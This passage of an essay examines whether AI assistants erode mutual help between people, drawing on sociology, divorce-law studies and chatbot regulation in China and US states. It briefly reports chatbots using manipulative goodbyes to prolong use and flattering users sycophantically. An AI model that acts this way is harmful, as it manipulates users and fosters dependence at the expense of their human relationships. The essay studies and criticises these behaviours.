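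The sociologist Allison Pugh makes a narrower argument about jobs such as teaching and counselling. She spent five years observing and interviewing more than 100 people who do such work, along with the engineers and managers trying to automate or oversee it. In an essay for TIME, she argues that students learn and patients recover partly because another person sees and understands them, and she calls this work of understanding others "connective labor". A machine can't take part in a human relationship, so when it replaces the teacher or counsellor, the relationship is lost even if the service is good.

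The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues seem to count against this, because people felt heard by a chatbot and became less lonely for a while. Pugh could reply that communities need people to be seen by someone, not just to feel seen, and no experiment on loneliness can refute that. But she also describes a paediatrician who doesn't invite patients to open up because too many others are waiting. Pugh's remedy is to give such workers fewer patients or students. Until that happens, someone who has to choose between a rushed doctor and an attentive chatbot may reasonably prefer the chatbot.

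### When people can't afford to leave

MacIntyre admitted that the relationships in which people help each other are also unequal in power, and that some people use them to dominate others. Marriage is an obvious example. In most American states before about 1970, a woman whose husband refused a divorce had to prove in court that he was at fault. If she left without a divorce, she couldn't remarry or take a share of their property. Many states then introduced unilateral divorce, which allows either spouse to end a marriage without the other's consent.

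Stevenson and Wolfers, in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), estimated the effects by comparing states that changed their laws at different times. They found that women's suicides fell by 8–10% on average over the next twenty years, domestic violence by about a third, and murders of women by their partners by about 10%. Men's suicides didn't clearly change.

Divorces alone can't explain such a large fall in violence. More than one couple in ten reported some violence, but the share of people who were married fell by only about 1–2% in the decade after a reform. The economists therefore think some people treated their spouses better because their spouses could now leave. In the model of repeated favours, an alternative ended a good arrangement because Maya and Tom lost less by refusing to help. An alternative can improve a bad relationship because the person suffering in it also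 has less to lose by leaving.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from these figures. Stevenson and Wolfers themselves warned that the fall in murders may have begun before the laws changed. For violence, they compared surveys from 1976 and 1985, but most of the reforms had happened before the first survey. Violence against wives fell by 1.7 percentage points in the states with new laws and rose by 2.5 points in the eleven comparison states, so more than half of the apparent benefit comes from that rise.

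*Revisiting Unilateral Divorce, Health, and Crime* (Assamidanov, Khalid and Stockham, 2022) repeated the analysis of suicides and murders with newer methods that avoid comparing states with others that had already changed their laws. After allowing for other differences between states, it found no significant effect on either. But its estimate for women's suicides was still a fall of about 7%, close to the original result, so the benefit is uncertain but not ruled out. In Mexico, *Don't Leave Me Alone* (Calabresi, 2024) found that physical violence by partners rose by 7.2% between five and nine years after unilateral divorce became legal, with no clear change before or after that period.

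People should be able to leave a violent marriage whatever these averages turn out to be. But the studies don't show that making people less dependent reliably makes them treat each other better.

An AI assistant can help a person escape smaller kinds of control in a relationship. For example, a woman who has just moved to a country may depend on her husband to translate letters from the bank and the immigration office. If an assistant can translate them, he can no longer control what she learns from them. But the assistant doesn't give her an income or somewhere to live, which are the main things a person needs in order to leave.

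### The Swedish theory of love

The historians Henrik Berggren and Lars Trägårdh describe a more ambitious case for independence, which they call the Swedish theory of love. It holds that people can have authentic relationships only if they are independent and equal and enter the relationship freely (Trägårdh, 2022). Berggren explains why in an interview for *The Swedish Theory of Love*, an episode of the podcast Crossing North. If a woman couldn't manage without her husband's income, he can't be sure whether she loves him or stays for the money, but if she could easily manage alone, he knows that she stays because she wants to.

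Swedish governments have passed several reforms in this spirit. They began taxing husbands and wives separately in 1971, offered students loans regardless of what their parents or spouses earned, and moved the duty to care for old people from families to the state. Trägårdh says that older Swedes would rather depend on the welfare state than on their children, but almost all of them want their children to visit.

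This argument shows that independence makes love easier to recognise, but not that it makes love more common. A son who no longer has to look after his mother may visit because he wants to, or he may not visit. We can't tell which will happen from the high levels of trust found in generous welfare states.

The argument also applies poorly to AI. Depending on each other for money or physical care can make people doubt each other's motives, but few people wonder whether a friend loves them only for their practical advice. AI mostly replaces small favours, which rarely trap anyone and, if Blau is right, help people learn to trust each other. It does much less to reduce the dependence for money and care that the Swedish reforms were meant to remove.

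Berggren doesn't think anyone can be truly independent, and he says a society of completely autonomous people would be "pretty horrible". He prefers people to depend on impersonal, fair public institutions rather than on a spouse or a church. Someone who relies on an AI assistant depends on a company instead. She can switch to a competitor, but she can't vote on how the company behaves the way a Swede can vote on elderly care.

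### What if relationships are all that is left?

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* (*Asterisk*, 2026), Clara Collier worries that AI could make people need each other more, whereas the arguments so far have assumed that it makes them need each other less. If AI does all the necessary work, people will no longer be able to earn respect through their jobs, and they may come to depend on relationships for status and identity. She looks at three groups that didn't get their status from work.

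The Duke of Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV, spent much of his life on disputes about rank, such as which officials could wear ceremonial headgear in front of dukes. In a 1984 study, Susan Ostrander described wealthy women in an American city who sat on the boards of hospitals and orchestras and raised money from people like themselves. About a third of them disliked this work but felt they had to do it, and one said she was satisfied by "that illusion of being useful."

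Collier's third group is the most relevant to mutual help. In 1957 and 1958 the sociologist Herbert Gans lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End. Most had insecure jobs that they thought little about, and they spent their evenings talking with relatives and childhood friends in each other's flats. It was a warm life, but people distrusted outsiders and might bully a boy for doing too well at school. They also distrusted anyone who tried to lead them, and so failed to organise when the city decided to demolish their neighbourhood.

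Collier concludes that when people's dignity depends on belonging to a group, they start to police who belongs and how members behave. A job lets people earn respect from strangers for what they do. But she could have chosen other groups, and hers differed from most people today in many ways. The courtiers had inherited their ranks, and Gans thought the West Enders' distrust was mostly a sensible response to poverty and hostile officials. Her examples show that people who depend heavily on each other aren't always kind or open-minded, but they don't prove that such societies must be narrow.

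The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), is more hopeful about a world in which AI does most other work. As machines make goods cheaper, he expects people to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, which includes services such as teaching, nursing and live performance that people value partly because a person provides them. Richer households already spend more on this sector. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is much wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

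Another economist, Philip Trammell, replied that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost none of their income on human performers. He thinks this is mostly because inventors keep coming up with other things to buy, and that AI will speed that up.

Even if Imas is right, paying for someone's attention is different from exchanging favours. A man who pays a personal trainer every week may enjoy her company, but he doesn't expect her to ask him for help when she moves house. Human attention could also become a luxury. In experiments that Imas ran with a colleague, people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that some others wouldn't be able to get it. If people come to value human company in the same way, they could end up competing for it as courtiers did at Versailles, rather than giving it to each other as friendly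 neighbours do.

### Can chosen ties replace needed ones?

Adam Smith offered a more hopeful view in the eighteenth century. As Collier describes it, he thought that once people could support themselves through work and trade, they no longer needed their friends to be useful allies and could choose friends they liked. On this view, AI would end some ties that people kept only out of need and leave more room for ties they choose.

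The ties people choose would then depend on affection alone. Some West Enders lost their old friendships when they took office jobs and moved to the suburbs. One family said people no longer visited because "they think we're rich". The friends had spent most of their evenings together for years, and probably thought they did so because they liked each other. As in Karnataka, probably few people decided to end these ties.

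Conflict may be an even harder test. Two mothers who share the school run and quarrel on Sunday have to speak to each other by Monday morning. If they only meet for coffee, either can put off apologising for a month, and by then it may be too awkward. A chatbot that takes its user's side could make her put it off even longer. But needing the lift can also make a mother apologise when she has done nothing wrong.

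Most American marriages lasted after either spouse became free to end them, which is some reason for optimism. But most couples share a home, money or children, so marriage is a poor example of a tie that nobody needs. Friendship is a better test and, consistent with the model, ties between acquaintances are more at risk than close friendships.

Some people are less able than others to choose their friends. Making friends takes time, health and often money, and other people have to want the friendship too. Few people may think of inviting a widower who is hard of hearing to dinner, but a neighbour who needs someone to take in her parcels might get to know him and invite him. If she no longer needs his help, an invitation depends on whether people enjoy his company.

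But a society built on exchanging favours would also fail some people. In the model, Maya stops helping Tom if he can never help her. Sesha can't return the care she receives except, as Kittay puts it, with her joy and her love. Kittay therefore rejects exchange between equals as the basis for how people should treat each other. She thinks society has a duty to support people like Sesha and those who look after them, whether or not anyone chose the relationship or will get anything back.

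## Product design and law meant to protect human ties

Most laws and company policies on chatbots are meant to prevent suicide, sexual content and compulsive use. Those are good reasons to regulate chatbots, but a boy can use one without any of these harms and still see less of his friends. A law can stop a chatbot from telling a lonely boy that it understands him better than his friends do. Getting him to phone one of those friends is much harder, and few laws or policies are meant to do that.

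### China's ban on aiming to replace social contact

China has gone furthest in using law to protect relationships between people. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described as a move beyond controlling content towards addressing wider risks to society. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Under Article 10, companies may not aim for their services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or make users dependent, according to a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). Article 8 also forbids companies to pander to users so much that users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships are damaged.

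Companies must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and let them leave without trying to keep them talking. They may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

The rules changed products before they took effect. Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba had told users they would withdraw tools for creating personalised companions. But someone who loses a favourite character may spend the evening watching videos instead of calling a friend.

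It may also be hard to prove that a company aims to replace social contact, and a chatbot can replace much of it without anyone intending this. Large providers must assess the safety of their services, including how many people use them and for how long, but they don't have to assess whether users see less of other people. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), so the regulators' power to suspend a service is probably the bigger threat.

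The rules exempt work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so they don't address cases where people stop asking an uncle about boilers because they can ask an AI. The Chinese government also doesn't object to artificial companionship as such, since Article 6 encourages companies to develop it for old people.

### American laws mostly protect minors

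New York's first AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. Companies must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. They must do so at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

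California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind users known to be minors every three hours to take a break. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people of any age to use them more. Legislators dropped this requirement. From July 2027 companies must report how often they refer users to crisis services (Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*), but this is a poor measure of whether users keep in touch with their families.

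Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025 because it might have effectively banned children from using chatbots, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that he signed a compromise, SB 1119, in September 2026 with OpenAI's support. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law limits minors' chatbot use to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. It also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, or claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship.

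These duties begin on 1 July 2027. SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for minors, including break reminders. The deletion apparently takes effect in January, which would leave California without those reminders for six months. The daily limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a child who reaches it can switch to another company's.

New York's second law, signed on 28 October 2026, bars 12 kinds of chatbot feature for minors. Its definition is broad enough to cover general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said the wording does not make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

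Twelve states had passed such laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The table lists the provisions that come closest to protecting ties between people. The wording for Washington comes from the bill published by the state legislature.

| Law | Whom the provision protects | In force from | What companies must do |
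|---|---|---|---|
| China | Everyone | 15 July 2026 | Not aim to replace social interaction |
| New York, 2026 law | Minors | 1 January 2027 | Not let chatbots encourage users to isolate themselves or claim a personal relationship with them |
| Washington | Minors | 1 January 2027 | Take reasonable measures against messages designed to promote isolation from family or friends |
| Colorado | Minors | 2027 | Take reasonable measures against responses that simulate "isolation from real-world supports" |
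| California, SB 1119 | Minors | 1 July 2027 | Take reasonable measures against encouraging reliance for emotional support |

European law is less specific. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions.

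All the American provisions in the table concern what a chatbot says. A chatbot that tells a girl to drop her friends is clearly harmful, but most displacement doesn't require such a message. She may have a pleasant conversation with the chatbot every evening and stop texting her friends. SB 1119 requires companies to assess risks including physical, financial and severe psychological harm, but a child could drift away from her friends without suffering any of these.

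Some provisions might even make human ties harder to protect. New York will stop chatbots from using personal matters that a minor mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. This may limit attachment, although memory made little difference to most results in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. But if a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she has quarreled with a friend, it can't ask her on Wednesday whether they have spoken since.

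### Do reminders change anything?

Reminders are the most common measure in these laws. Five states require them every three hours for all users, and Connecticut and Washington require them every hour for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human helps only those who have forgotten or never knew. Users who know they are talking to a machine still seem to feel the comfort that De Freitas and colleagues measured and the reluctance to apologise that Cheng and colleagues found.

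Reminders that a chatbot isn't human could also backfire. The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Reminding them of this could lead them to confide more. It could also distress isolated people by making them feel that nobody is there. The argument draws on research into why people confide in chatbots, not on a trial of the notices these laws require, so the size of the risk is unknown.

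Few people talk to a chatbot for three hours, so a break reminder at that point would reach at most a small group of very heavy users. Yet the French participants became lonelier after being asked to have as little as one personal conversation a day.

Research on online gambling gives some idea of how well such reminders might work for heavy users. Michael Auer and colleagues (2014) studied a pop-up message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on a slot machine. Nine times as many people stopped at that point after the message was introduced, but they were still only about 1% of those who saw it.

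Strict time limits are difficult to enforce. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no fall in heavy gaming afterwards, although their data didn't separate children from adults.

The rules about leaving a conversation have better evidence behind them, since the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas describes keep people talking longer. China and Washington both restrict such tactics, so their rules should reduce use at least a little. But users might then watch television alone rather than go to see a friend.

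### What developers have tried

In October 2025 OpenAI published figures on emotional reliance, by which it meant attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened attachment. It also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version.

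This is a large improvement in the model's replies. But the test doesn't measure what users do after they close the app, so it can't show whether a man who was told that friends matter then called one. It also covers only people whose messages reveal attachment, which excludes someone who shows none but has stopped asking colleagues for help.

Anthropic takes a similar approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the model should behave. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, but should also help that person find other sources of support. The general test for reliance is whether the person would approve of it on reflection. A programmer who doesn't want to learn how to fix a script may approve of depending on Claude to do it, but a widower who wants more friends may not approve of talking to Claude every night. This test addresses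 the concern about human ties more directly than a time limit does, but a model often has to guess what its user would approve of.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, after first limiting them to two hours a day. Researchers could test whether the change helped by asking users just under and just over 18 how much time they spend with friends. Some teenagers will have lied about their age or moved to another app, which would make any benefit look smaller.

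### Assistants that send people to each other

An assistant could also give people a reason to contact someone. After explaining how to bleed a radiator, it might mention that the user's uncle, whom the user talked about last week, has the same boiler. People would soon tire of such suggestions if they came with every answer. They would work best where the other person has something to add, such as knowledge of the family or practical help.

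Dunn's experiment, in which preparing with AI made people more likely to have a difficult conversation, is the best sign that such designs could work. An assistant could also introduce people. The first-year students at UBC became less lonely when researchers paired them to text each other, and software could easily arrange such pairs. It would need to choose the pairs carefully, because in Shirado and Christakis's game, bots that introduced players to generous people gave selfish players more chances to exploit the generous ones.

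AI can also mediate between people who disagree. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested a system called the Habermas Machine on thousands of people in Britain. People in small groups each wrote their opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the whole group might accept, then revised the chosen statement after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

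The mediation was impressive, but it did little to build ties because the members wrote to the machine instead of to each other. They might have reached an agreement without learning whom in the group they could trust. Two flatmates who settled every dispute this way would have the same problem as the drivers whose cars swerved for them.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control to talk to each other. In some pairs, AI offered one person politer ways to phrase a message before sending it. The other person rated the conversation more highly, although neither side changed its view on guns. Jess Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) found that AI-suggested replies made conversations friendlier, but that people thought less of a partner they suspected of using them.

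### Who would build the less convenient product?

People often choose the easier option, as when participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the sycophantic chatbot. Companies earn money when people keep using or paying for their products. A company whose assistant often sends users elsewhere may lose them to a competitor, even if many of those users would like to see more of their friends. Laws can help because they apply to competitors too.

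Regulators would need a way to tell whether a product affects human contact, and no common measure exists. Companies could develop one fairly cheaply. They already test new features by giving them to randomly chosen users and seeing who comes back. They could also ask a sample of these users, with their consent, about the favours they exchange with other people.

Such tests would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a test needs about 16/d² people in each group, or about 6,400 for an effect of 0.05 SD. That is more than most of the trials in earlier sections could recruit, but a small number for a company with a billion users.

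### Is it paternalistic to steer adults towards each other?

Adults may reasonably object that their friendships are none of a software company's business. A woman who would rather ask Claude about her taxes than owe her brother-in-law a favour hasn't made a mistake that needs correcting. Advice to turn to other people could also be bad, because an assistant that keeps suggesting she talk to her husband may not know how he treats her.

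In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, compares China's draft rules with the first New York and California laws. In Xin's account, American law lets users decide how close to get to an AI and bear the consequences, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their social relationships. Newer state laws move closer to the Chinese approach for minors but still leave adults mostly free to choose.

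One reply is that chatbots already steer people. An app that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye interferes with her choice, so banning this tactic gives her more freedom. People also sometimes keep choosing things they don't like, as some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues did with their chatbots.

Another reply is that these choices affect other people. The villagers in Karnataka who never borrowed lost ties because of what their neighbours did, and protecting them wouldn't be paternalistic. This supports measures such as paying for places where people can meet, but it hardly justifies pressing anyone to ask a neighbour for a recipe, since nobody has a right to be asked.

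Assistants could avoid much of the objection by asking users what they want. Someone who has just moved to a new city could tell an assistant to suggest talking to a person whenever that might help, and turn the setting off if it became annoying. The people who most need such a setting may be the least likely to choose it, but ignoring it leaves them no worse off. If an assistant instead lectured a lonely man about friendship every evening, he might switch to a chatbot that didn't mention it.
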